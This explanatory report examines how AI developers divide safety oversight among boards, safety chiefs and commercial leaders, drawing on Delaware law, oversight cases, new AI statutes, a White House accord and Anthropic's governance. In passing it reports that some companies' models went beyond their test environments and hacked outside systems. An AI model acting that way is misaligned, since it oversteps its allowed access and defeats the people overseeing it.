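# Board and executive responsibility for AI safety: how companies divide oversight between technical and commercial leaders

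## What boards and executives decide about AI risk

A company that builds or uses artificial intelligence (AI) has to decide who may approve a risky system, who may stop it, and who is accountable for any harm. The board of directors formally has the final say, but the people who know most about a given system usually work well below the board and often want different things. Technical leaders, such as a chief scientist, are executives mainly responsible for research, engineering, security or safety. Commercial leaders are responsible for revenue, products, customers or finance. Corporate law mostly lets companies decide how to divide authority between the two groups.

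The problem also depends on the kind of company. AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, train the most capable general-purpose models. Their central decision is whether to release a model to the public, to selected customers or to their own staff. They can test the model, retrain it or hold it back. Deploying companies buy AI and use it in their own products or operations, as an insurer does when it uses a model to sort claims. The insurer never sees the training and relies on the supplier's account of the tests, but it decides which claims the model handles, which ones a person checks, and when to switch the model off.

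### Boards, committees and chief executives

Many large American companies incorporate in Delaware, so Delaware law is the usual starting point. Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*, the board manages the company or directs those who do, and in practice it mostly directs. *The Delaware Way*, a guide on the state's website, lists long-term plans and the hiring and firing of executives among the board's decisions. Directors work part-time and learn about the company's products largely from its executives. The code protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers and from carefully chosen experts, although the guide says they should read such reports critically.

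A board committee consists of one or more directors. The board can give a committee all but a few of its powers, such as changing the bylaws. A board safety committee, which oversees the safety of the company's AI, may therefore have the power to block a model or only the right to be told about it.

The chief executive is the most senior person responsible for operations. Other officers have whatever titles and duties the bylaws or the board give them, so these provisions do not require a company to have a head of safety.

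An independent director is a board member who is not an executive and has no material tie to the company. In *Separation of Ownership and Control*, the economists Fama and Jensen (1983) described outside directors, a group that includes every director who is not a manager, as arbiters when managers disagree. Outside directors also handle tasks where managers have a conflict of interest, such as setting executive pay. Fama and Jensen thought these directors would stay honest to protect their reputations, but expected the managers on a board to have more influence because they know the business in detail. This is awkward for AI oversight because the directors with the least stake in a launch may also understand the model least.

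Some companies, including some in AI, have chosen to be public benefit corporations. These are for-profit companies whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public purpose written into the charter. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company may consider other people's interests only as far as this helps the stockholders financially, according to a note by the law firm Cooley, *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026). *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations*, a note by the law firm Weil, reports that nearly two dozen Delaware public benefit corporations are publicly traded or plan to be soon.

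Public benefit corporation status gives directors more discretion but gives outsiders very little power over them. Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations*, directors owe no duty to the people who benefit from the public purpose. Only stockholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue to enforce the balancing duty. In a listed company, the threshold is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. The company must report to stockholders on its public purpose at least every two years, but it need not publish the report.

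Delaware's Court of Chancery first ruled on the duties of public benefit corporation directors on July 29, 2026. According to *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, 2026), stockholders had challenged a financing that could raise two investors' stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. The court dismissed the claims under a provision that protects directors whose decision is informed and disinterested, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. The case concerned a financing, but the same test would presumably protect a board that delayed an AI model for the public's sake or one that released it after weighing the danger.

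### Who may propose, decide and veto

At a hypothetical AI developer, the product chief wants to ship a new model on Monday because customers are waiting and a rival is about to launch. The safety chief wants three more weeks to test whether the model gives real help to people planning cyberattacks. Whether the model ships on Monday depends largely on the two chiefs' decision rights, meaning who may propose, advise on, make, veto or review the decision.

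Economists have a standard reason for not giving all of these rights to one person. Fama and Jensen divide a decision into four steps: initiation (drawing up the proposal), ratification (choosing which proposals go ahead), implementation, and monitoring (measuring and rewarding people's performance). Because managers who own little of a company bear little of the gain or loss from their decisions, the people who initiate and implement a decision should not have sole power to ratify and monitor it. On this view, somebody other than the product chief ought to approve the launch. But Fama and Jensen's controls are meant to protect the owners' money, and an approver who protects it faithfully may still approve a launch that harms people outside the company.

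*Who has the "D"?*, by Paul Rogers and Marcia Blenko of the management consultancy Bain, sets out a more practical scheme. It assigns people to recommend, agree, perform, give input or decide. Those in the "agree" role have a veto, while advice from those who give input can be rejected.

The five rights used here draw on both schemes. A proposer puts forward a plan, usually with a date. An adviser gives an opinion that the decider should consider but may reject. The decider commits the company. A veto holder can block that decision but cannot replace it with another. A reviewer examines the decision, usually afterwards, and can press for different rules or different people next time.

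| Who holds which right | What happens on Monday |
|---|---|
| The product chief proposes and decides; the safety chief advises | The model ships unless the product chief has a change of heart. The warning survives as a memo. |
| The product chief proposes; the safety chief advises; the chief executive decides | The outcome turns on how the chief executive weighs lost sales against a possible harm. |
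| The product chief decides; the safety chief has a veto | The model does not ship. The two start bargaining over a shorter test or a smaller release. |
| The safety chief decides; the product chief advises | Testing runs for three weeks and perhaps longer, since the safety chief does not answer for the lost sales. |
| The chief executive decides; a board safety committee reviews | The chief executive's choice stands, and the directors discuss it at their next meeting. |
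| The chief executive decides; a board safety committee has a veto | The launch waits until the directors can meet. They judge it from papers that the two chiefs wrote. |

A safety chief's veto can be weaker than it looks. In Bain's scheme, anyone who uses a veto must offer an alternative or take the matter to the decider. The safety chief might therefore propose a release to 200 vetted customers on Monday and to everyone else after the tests. If the matter goes to a chief executive who can overrule the objection, the safety chief can only make the chief executive consider it. That is useful, but it will not stop a chief executive who is determined to release. The veto is also weak if the chief executive can dismiss the safety chief without the board's consent. Fama and Jensen expected that top managers would lose their jobs only with that consent, because otherwise colleagues could punish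 them for telling the board the truth.

Boards and executives also decide whether a model can be released without explicit approval. If tests are unfinished and nobody has signed anything, the model waits when its release requires the safety chief's signature, but ships when only a formal objection can stop it. The person who sets the release date has a less obvious influence, because once the sales staff have promised customers a date, every further test counts as a delay.

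### The three lines model

The three lines model divides the everyday work of managing risk across a whole company, whereas decision rights apply to a single launch. The model's origins are obscure, but it spread widely after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. The best-known version comes from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional body. The IIA issued a new version on July 8, 2026, aimed mainly at boards, according to its *Statements of Position*. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) notes that the core structure is unchanged. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) works out how AI companies could use the model.

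The people who build and sell the product are the first line, and they own its risks. In Schuett's version, this line includes everyone from research leads or product managers up to the executive in charge of research or product development. At the invented company, it includes the engineers who train the model to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks. Clear ownership should prevent a common problem, in which two teams each assume the other is handling a risk and neither does. Schuett advised against splitting the top responsibility between executives because sharing dilutes it. This advice conflicts with making technical and commercial leaders jointly responsible, as some companies may want to do.

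Risk managers, lawyers and compliance staff form the second line. They supply expertise that the builders lack, and they monitor and challenge the builders' work. For instance, a security specialist might notice that the engineers tried only requests in English and overlooked other languages.

Internal auditors, the third line, check the work of both groups and report to the board. They might discover that the reassuring test results came from an earlier version of the model. Schuett wanted them to catch safeguards that look good on paper but fail in practice, and to give directors a source of information other than the executives they oversee. Auditors stay out of management's decisions to remain independent, so they would have no vote on Monday's launch. Schuett noted that in 2022, medium-sized AI research labs usually had no internal audit team.

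The safety chief's place in the IIA's model is not obvious, because the staff who assess dangers, set safeguards and check that they work do some of the builders' work and some of the second line's, which is to challenge the builders. The IIA accepts such blends, and holds that risk staff are never fully independent of management, whoever they report to. Schuett thought AI companies should arguably avoid giving second-line duties to their technical safety teams, which rarely saw themselves as risk managers. The model also doesn't settle whether the safety chief should have a veto, because staff can have a duty to challenge the builders with or without one.

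Schuett collected criticisms that bankers and auditors have made of the three lines of defense model over decades. Companies have often rewarded the first line for profit over caution. Risk staff work close to the profit-seekers and pick up their attitudes, lack the skill to argue with them, or see only what the builders choose to show them. Layers of checking can also make people complacent because, as Davies and Zhivitskaya wrote in 2018, "when there are several people in charge—no one really is".

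The model is popular, but whether it reduces harm is unknown. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model said their organization followed it. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it works. The nearest evidence concerns only internal audit. In one survey of 37 heads of audit at multinationals in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of other units. The sample was small, and perceived risk is a poor measure of actual harm.

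Schuett also found no sign in 2022 that the big technology companies or the AI labs had adopted the model. But since 2025, developers who sign the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for developers of the most advanced models, must describe in their safety frameworks who is responsible for managing severe risks. These frameworks are policies that link dangerous capabilities to safeguards. A company with a written framework can still lack some risk management roles. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the framework of G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, at 25% for having an executive risk officer and zero for having a committee that advises management on risk.

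### Why the two sides see different evidence

The product chief and the safety chief would disagree even if both were honest and equally public-spirited, because revenue arrives within weeks and is tracked, while serious harm is rare, hard to predict, and falls partly on people outside the company.

Suppose, with invented figures, that each week of delay costs the company $2 million in profit, so three weeks cost $6 million. The safety chief believes there is a 2% chance that the model has a flaw that would cause $1 billion of damage, and that the extra tests would catch such a flaw half the time. Waiting then prevents an expected 0.02 × 0.5 × $1 billion = $10 million of damage, so the delay is worthwhile, leaving aside what customers lose by waiting. But if the company would pay for only a tenth of the damage, its own expected saving is $1 million, and the delay loses it an expected $5 million.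 Directors of a public benefit corporation may count the other $9 million in its own right, while directors of an ordinary company may count it only to the extent that the damage would also hurt stockholders, for example by harming the company's reputation.

The 2% is also a guess. If the true figure is 1%, the expected damage prevented drops to $5 million and the delay no longer pays for anyone. It would take many launches to learn which figure is right. A company that shipped 20 such models without the extra tests would have about a 67% chance of seeing no disaster at a 2% risk, and about an 82% chance at a 1% risk. Twenty launches without a disaster would therefore be weak evidence, though they would look like proof to a commercial leader. Meanwhile, the product chief can support the case for launching with signed orders.

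### When one person holds both roles

In many young companies, one founder is both lead scientist and chief executive. Delaware law allows one person to hold any number of offices unless the company's charter or bylaws forbid it.

Letting a founder both manage and control decisions can have advantages. Fama and Jensen argued that small organizations benefit from combining the two roles when one or a few people hold the relevant knowledge. The founder may understand the tests better than any director could, and departments do not have to summarize the results for one another. But Fama and Jensen added that the people who decide should also be the main owners, so that they bear the losses from their own mistakes. A founder who owns much of an AI developer does lose money when a product fails, but bears only part of the harm if the company's AI is used in a cyberattack on a hospital.

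In larger companies, they saw a dominant chief executive as a possible sign that nobody was separately controlling decisions, but they expected such dominance to come more often from skill in working with the company's controls. Outsiders will struggle to tell which is true, and the board may too. When two executives quarrel over a launch, the quarrel alerts the directors that there is something to look into. A founder who alone weighs sales against safety can decide quickly, and the directors may never learn that there was a case for waiting.

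## What law and public commitments require of directors and officers

Delaware law lets a company choose whether the product chief, the safety chief or the chief executive approves a launch. But under the duty of oversight, directors and officers must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that reports serious risks to them, and they must heed what it reports. Lawmakers in Europe and three American states have also written rules specifically for AI developers, and in September 2026 six companies made promises at the White House.

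### The duty of oversight

Lawyers often call this the Caremark duty, after a health care company that paid about $250 million in fines and reimbursements over payments to doctors who referred patients to it. Stockholders sued the directors for failing to prevent the payments to doctors. In 1996, Chancellor William Allen of the Court of Chancery wrote that directors must try in good faith to have an adequate reporting system, but only a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight would make them liable. He called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win with.

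Delaware's Supreme Court adopted this standard in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). *AI in the Boardroom* (Bafus, Bell and Grasso, 2026), a note by the law firm Fenwick, says directors can breach the duty by utterly failing to set up any reporting system or controls, or by setting one up and then consciously failing to monitor it. The court treated the duty to act in good faith as part of the duty of loyalty. This matters because a Delaware charter can excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith.

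Courts dismissed most of these claims early until *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) gave stockholders more hope. The case concerned Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice cream maker whose products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Managers had received reports of contamination, but the board's minutes showed no regular discussion of food safety. No board committee oversaw it, and no procedure required managers to report on it to the directors. Blue Bell argued that it had followed food regulations and that managers reported to the board on operations. The Delaware Supreme Court thought this was not enough, because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream and the directors needed their own system for monitoring it. The ruling let the case go ahead without deciding whether the directors were liable.

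In 2021, Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn let similar claims proceed against the directors of Boeing, after two crashes of its 737 MAX airliner killed 346 people. According to the stockholders, no board committee was responsible for airplane safety, and executives reported on it when they chose to. After the first crash, the directors accepted the executives' assurances that the plane was safe. The stockholders could therefore argue both that the board had no proper reporting system and that it had ignored a glaring warning. The case settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid to Boeing and not to the passengers' families, because an oversight claim belongs to the company.

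A less famous 2019 ruling, involving Clovis Oncology, is closer to a dispute about model tests. Clovis was developing a lung cancer drug, and the rules of its clinical trial allowed it to count only tumor responses confirmed by a later scan. Executives also reported unconfirmed responses, which made the drug look more effective. Stockholders alleged that the directors had seen evidence of this and done nothing, and the Court of Chancery let the claim proceed. Directors of an AI developer could face a similar claim if they ignored evidence that the company was departing from its published test methods, at least where a law required the company to follow them.

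Model safety is probably as central to a company that sells little except AI models as food safety was to Blue Bell. This argument is harder to make for Google or Meta, which earn most of their money from advertising, though Boeing also had large businesses besides airliners.

Even where the duty applies in full, it requires rather little of a board. Directors who discuss model safety every quarter, follow up on warnings and require the safety chief to report to them have probably done enough, even if the product chief makes every release decision. The cases concern what directors are told and whether they respond, and leave the company to decide who makes which decisions.

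Some of the reports may come from AI, for instance if a company uses one model to monitor others for misbehavior. Bafus and colleagues argue that directors need an informed view of what such a monitor looks for, how the company chose it and whether it escalates serious problems, but don't need a deep technical understanding of it. On this reading, directors could breach the duty by consciously ignoring evidence that the monitor misses problems, even if they act on every alert it produces. Bafus and colleagues suggest comparing its alerts with the concerns of auditors and regulators.

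### When two executives see the same warning

In January 2023, Vice Chancellor Travis Laster ruled that officers, like directors, have a duty of oversight. Stockholders of McDonald's had sued David Fairhurst, its former head of human resources, for ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. Laster reasoned that directors depend on officers for information, so officers must gather it and pass it on. A chief executive's duty covers the whole company. Other officers need to set up reporting systems only within their own areas. They generally have to address warning signs or report them upward only in those areas too, though a particularly egregious sign elsewhere might oblige them to speak up.

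The hypothetical developer described earlier has a launch planned for Monday. On Friday, a tester sends the product chief and the safety chief a report that the model has written working code for an attack on a hospital's network. This danger clearly falls within the safety chief's job, so the safety chief must deal with the problem or take it to the chief executive or the board. After that, the ruling does not require the safety chief to stop the launch, which a safety chief without a veto could not do anyway.

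The product chief's obligation depends more on how the company defines the job. If the job includes the product's safety, the product chief must also act or report. If it covers only features, prices and sales, the product chief can argue that the warning belonged to the safety chief, and that trusting a colleague to handle it was not bad faith. Working attack code might be egregious enough to defeat this argument, but a worrying test score might not. Making safety solely the safety chief's job may therefore weaken the product chief's legal reason to care about it. Schuett's version of the three lines model avoids this by making the people who build and sell the product responsible for its risks.

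The chief executive cannot use the product chief's argument, and neither can directors once the report reaches them. This gives the safety chief some leverage, because a written warning to the board makes it much harder for anyone to claim later that they did not know. But it also gives colleagues who favor launching a reason to keep warnings out of writing.

A modest response to a warning can satisfy the court. A few weeks after the ruling on officers, Laster dismissed the claims against McDonald's directors. They knew about the harassment, but they had worked with management on new policies and training and brought in outside consultants. An AI developer's board that ordered a week of extra tests and then approved the launch would have a similar defense, even if the tests later proved inadequate.

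### Why most oversight claims fail

Plaintiffs have to show bad faith, which means directors or officers knew they were neglecting their duty. Poor judgment is not enough. In *Segway v. Cai* (2023), the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim that a former president of Segway, the scooter company, had ignored problems such as falling sales. The court did not want the duty of oversight to become a way to punish executives for everyday business trouble.

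Courts also distinguish between breaking the law and taking a business risk. In 2009, the Court of Chancery dismissed claims that Citigroup's directors had ignored warning signs about subprime mortgages, because even a costly misjudgment of the market is not a failure of oversight. In a 2011 case about the coal company Massey Energy, the same court wrote that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers," meaning that directors may not break the law to make a profit.

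Dangerous but lawful conduct fits this division badly, and much AI risk has been of that kind. The nearest guide is two Court of Chancery rulings on cybersecurity. *Sorenson* (2021) concerned a data breach at the hotel group Marriott. As Bafus and colleagues note, the court wrote that corporate governance "must evolve" to address cybersecurity risks, but it dismissed the claims. In 2022 it dismissed claims against directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose compromised product had let Russian hackers into its customers' networks. The stockholders alleged that the full board had not discussed cybersecurity for more than two years, but they did not show that the company had broken any cybersecurity law, and the court thought the board's weak reporting fell short of bad faith. Directors of a developer whose model helped an attacker could make much the same defense, unless the company had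 broken a specific rule.

Stockholders may also have trouble getting evidence. They usually start by asking to inspect the company's records, and since March 2025 Delaware law has limited them mainly to formal documents, such as minutes and papers that went to the board. They may never see a safety chief's warning that went only to the chief executive. But years of minutes that never mention model safety would help their case, as Blue Bell's minutes did for its stockholders.

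In May 2026, Bafus and colleagues wrote only that "AI oversight may follow this trend", and cited no Delaware ruling applying the duty to AI. The facts for such a case may already exist. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a September 2026 report in *The New York Times* that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If stockholders sued, the court would want to know whether the warnings concerned illegal conduct, and whether the executives had ignored them or had considered them and disagreed.

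People harmed by a model have to rely on other kinds of law. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in a California court in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide sued over ChatGPT's conversations with their son. They named Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as a defendant and alleged that the company had cut safety tests short to rush out its GPT-4o model. OpenAI has denied that ChatGPT caused the death. The parents' claims include negligence, which does not require bad faith, so plaintiffs like them can challenge a release decision that would probably not support an oversight claim.

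### What AI rules require inside the company

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers can show that they comply by following the Commission's voluntary code, which carries no fine of its own, or they can decline to sign it and show compliance another way, as Meta chose to do in 2025.

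The code's Safety & Security Chapter goes further into the organization chart than Delaware law does. Its commitment on allocating responsibility divides the work into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The chapter also sets out an arrangement that the Commission will presume to be adequate:

- A board committee, or another suitable independent body, oversees how the company manages severe risks.
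- Executives in charge of activities that create the risks, such as the head of research or the head of product, own them.
- At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors the owners. This person may not also run research or product development.
- A head of internal audit, or someone in a similar position, gives the board assurance that the system works.

Under this commitment, the hypothetical developer's product chief would own the risk of the attack code and could not leave it to the safety chief. A chief scientist who runs research could not serve as the independent monitor, however much that person cared about safety. Signatories must also give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power. The commitment does not specify who makes the release decision, though elsewhere in the code signatories agree to proceed only if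 they judge the risks acceptable.

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that develop the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house, and what internal governance ensures that it does so. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

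SB 53 also requires developers to let safety staff report dangers anonymously. Developers must share these reports with their officers and directors at least once a quarter, but not with any officer or director accused in them. Directors who receive a report would find it hard to claim later that they didn't know about the danger.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, for developers above the same revenue threshold. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), they will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, and a first violation can cost up to $1 million. Later violations can cost up to $3 million. Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require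 annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. OpenAI alone has also accepted conditions from the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

The American fines are small for companies of this size. In the invented example above, each week of delay cost the developer $2 million, twice California's maximum for one violation. A commercial leader who considered only the fines might treat SB 53 as a modest cost of launching on time. By contrast, a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue could face a European fine of up to $300 million.

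That calculation is risky under Delaware law, because directors may not knowingly let a company break the law even when the fine is cheaper than compliance. A developer that ignores its own published framework can violate SB 53. If directors knew and did nothing, stockholders could point to a legal violation, which was missing in the SolarWinds case. A state law with low fines may therefore influence boards more than its penalties suggest. But developers can reduce their exposure by writing vague frameworks, since a promise to give safety "appropriate weight" is hard to break. SB 53 also lets the company choose who decides, so a framework that let the product chief alone decide on releases could presumably comply.

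Congress could replace these state laws with a federal one. On June 2, 2026, OpenAI proposed what it called "reverse federalism", in which a federal law would codify recent and pending state laws (Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares state bills with foreign approaches and describes a broad consensus taking shape, but also continuing disagreement among governments over definitions and scope. Such disagreements have held up legislation before.

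### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord followed incidents in which models from three of the signatories went beyond their test environments. Each of the six companies promised four layers of controls and audits.

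The accord had no dates until December 3, when the White House announced deadlines after a meeting with the companies. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (The Jerusalem Post) and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) report the terms. SpaceX took part in the meeting as the owner of xAI.

| Layer | What each company promised | Deadline |
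|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and keep them from hacking other systems | Announce a plan by December 31, 2026; have minimum standards in place by January 31, 2027 |
| Internal checking team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by December 31, 2026 |
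| External auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by December 31, 2026; no date for finishing an audit |
| Independent board committee | Oversee the work, receive reports from the control teams and both sets of auditors, and ensure that problems get fixed | "Aim" to meet by January 31, 2027 |

The layers resemble the three lines model with an outside auditor added. The board committee is the most useful addition for dividing power between executives, because auditors who report to independent directors do not have to rely on the chief executive to pass on bad news. Neither Blue Bell nor Boeing had a committee overseeing the danger that killed its customers. However, the wording in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) does not expressly let the committee delay a model's release. The committee might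 claim that power because it must "ensure" that the company fixes problems, but a chief executive could reply that the company can fix them after launch.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Mascellino notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. This freedom is a more serious weakness than the lack of fines, because an auditor assesses whether a company's controls operate as intended, and the company decides what they are intended to do. If its only control against cyberattacks is a filter that screens requests in English, an auditor could truthfully report that the filter works, even though it misses requests in other languages.

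The accord's signatories and the administration argue that the companies can act responsibly without new regulation. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. Basu reports that David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta stressed that the public needs to be confident the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia argued that safety is how companies earn trust. The need for trust gives commercial leaders their own reason to support audits, though customers can reward only the safety they can see. Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed the accord but called it only "a start".

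Speed is a better argument for the accord than trust, because the companies agreed to hire auditors about three months after signing, whereas audits under Illinois's law do not begin until 2028. The signatories also accepted that it may make sense to write these steps into law over time. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the framework a positive step in many ways but says that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered.

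The government can also pressure companies without a statute. In October, its AI task force told the developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Companies that depend on federal contracts or goodwill may take such a warning seriously. But this pressure depends on what officials want at the time, and they may also want American companies to release models quickly.

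Existing law may also give the promises some force. A company that announced an independent auditor and then kept the auditor away from its models could face claims that it had misled customers or investors. Directors would run a further risk under Delaware's duty of oversight, because a committee that receives audit reports has to respond to them. SpaceX is an exception, since it moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024. For the other companies, the accord could make it harder for directors to stay uninformed, although nobody can force a company to create the committee.

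Wheeler's objection therefore holds for the most important choices. The companies will decide for themselves how strict the controls are and what the auditor may examine, and none of the deadlines announced in December requires them to publish the auditors' findings.

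## Who appoints the directors of AI developers and who can overrule them

Six companies promised at the White House to have board committees, but the directors on them can resist commercial pressure only as long as the people who appoint them allow it. In an ordinary Delaware company, stockholders elect the directors every year, and holders of a majority of the votes can usually remove them without giving a reason. If a board delays a profitable model for a year, stockholders may therefore replace it before the delay ends.

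At Anthropic, a trust with no financial stake in the company elects most of the directors. A nonprofit foundation appoints all of OpenAI's directors. At Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX, founders hold most of the voting power.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, lawyers who helped design it, explain the reasoning behind it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Anthropic's founders believed that laws did not yet restrain AI companies as they restrain other powerful industries, and that the company could lead on safety only if it succeeded commercially. They wanted a structure that would commit Anthropic to safety and still let investors make money.

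Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, which at first let it elect one of the company's five directors. Its share of the board grew as time passed and the company raised money. Anthropic says in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it designed the arrangement to insulate the trustees from any financial interest in the company.

Anthropic chose the first trustees, and the trustees now choose their own successors, who serve one-year terms. The trustees must consult the company's directors and chief executive about each appointment. They can ask for any information they reasonably need, but Anthropic may withhold some of it, for example to protect customers' secrets.

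In late October 2026 Anthropic's trust had four members and one empty seat. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists Stubbs's fellow trustees as Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve. None of the four became known through work on AI safety. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Trustees like these may be good at judging whether an executive is honest, but they would need help judging whether a test of a model was sound.

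The empty seat belonged to Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, who left the trust in August to become an Anthropic executive. His move shows that a trustee who owns no shares may still hope for a job at the company, though it need not have affected his work as a trustee. *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, who calls the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

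*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, under the company's prospectus, Anthropic's trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They choose directors and advise executives on major decisions, especially about AI's risks. Outsiders can see whom the trustees choose, but will rarely learn what advice they gave or whether executives listened to it.

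Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, describes a stronger trust that can block important decisions under undisclosed terms. Both accounts could be right if the blocking power covers only rare events. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic must warn the trust before taking certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The writer presumes this gives the trust time to stop such a step through its directors.

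The trust's control of the board has also been less steady than the share structure suggests. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, had joined the board, which gave directors appointed by the trust a majority. One of them, Jay Kreps, resigned a month later, leaving three directors from the trust and three others. The company's charter let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break ties in most cases, so he and the two other directors whom the trust had not elected could have outvoted the trust's three. The trust still had not filled the seat in early October, about five months later, although the trustees could have restored their majority at any time by appointing somebody.

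### What changed when Anthropic listed its shares

Anthropic filed its prospectus on October 26, 2026, and its shares began trading on November 19. The month before the filing, it asked shareholders to approve a special class of stock for its seven co-founders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The company now has five classes of stock. The terms in the table come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

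| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the co-founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes, from a single share | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors; no general votes | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
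| N | Strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

Before the listing, holders of common stock elected two of the seven directors, Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president. Investors with preferred stock elected a third, Yasmin Razavi, and the trust elected the other four. The trust still elects four, but the founders' 50.1% now decides the other three, so outside investors can no longer fill a seat without the founders' agreement.

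Suppose the trust has filled all four of its seats, and its directors want to delay a model that the Amodeis want to release. Those directors can win the vote four to three if the dispute reaches the board, and the founders cannot vote them out. They could also dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive. But he would stay on the board as long as the founders kept electing him, and the trust's directors would have to find someone else to lead a company whose other founders might side with him. The dispute also may not reach the board, because Frazier found no explicit rule in the prospectus requiring the board to make this kind of decision.

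The founders' share is voted as a majority of the founders who remain in their joint company decide. If all seven remain, Amodei needs the support of three others. If the founders can't form a majority, the share's votes generally split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Public investors therefore have real influence only when the founders are divided.

The founders' share of the votes far exceeds their financial stake. Lichtenberg reports that each owns about 240 million shares and that 846.8 million shares is about 5% of the company, so the seven together own roughly 10%. Each has pledged to give away 80% of this stake, which would leave them with about 2% of the company and the same 50.1% of the votes. They would then have less reason to chase profit, but they would also lose little money if they ran the company badly, which was Fama and Jensen's worry about managers with small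 stakes.

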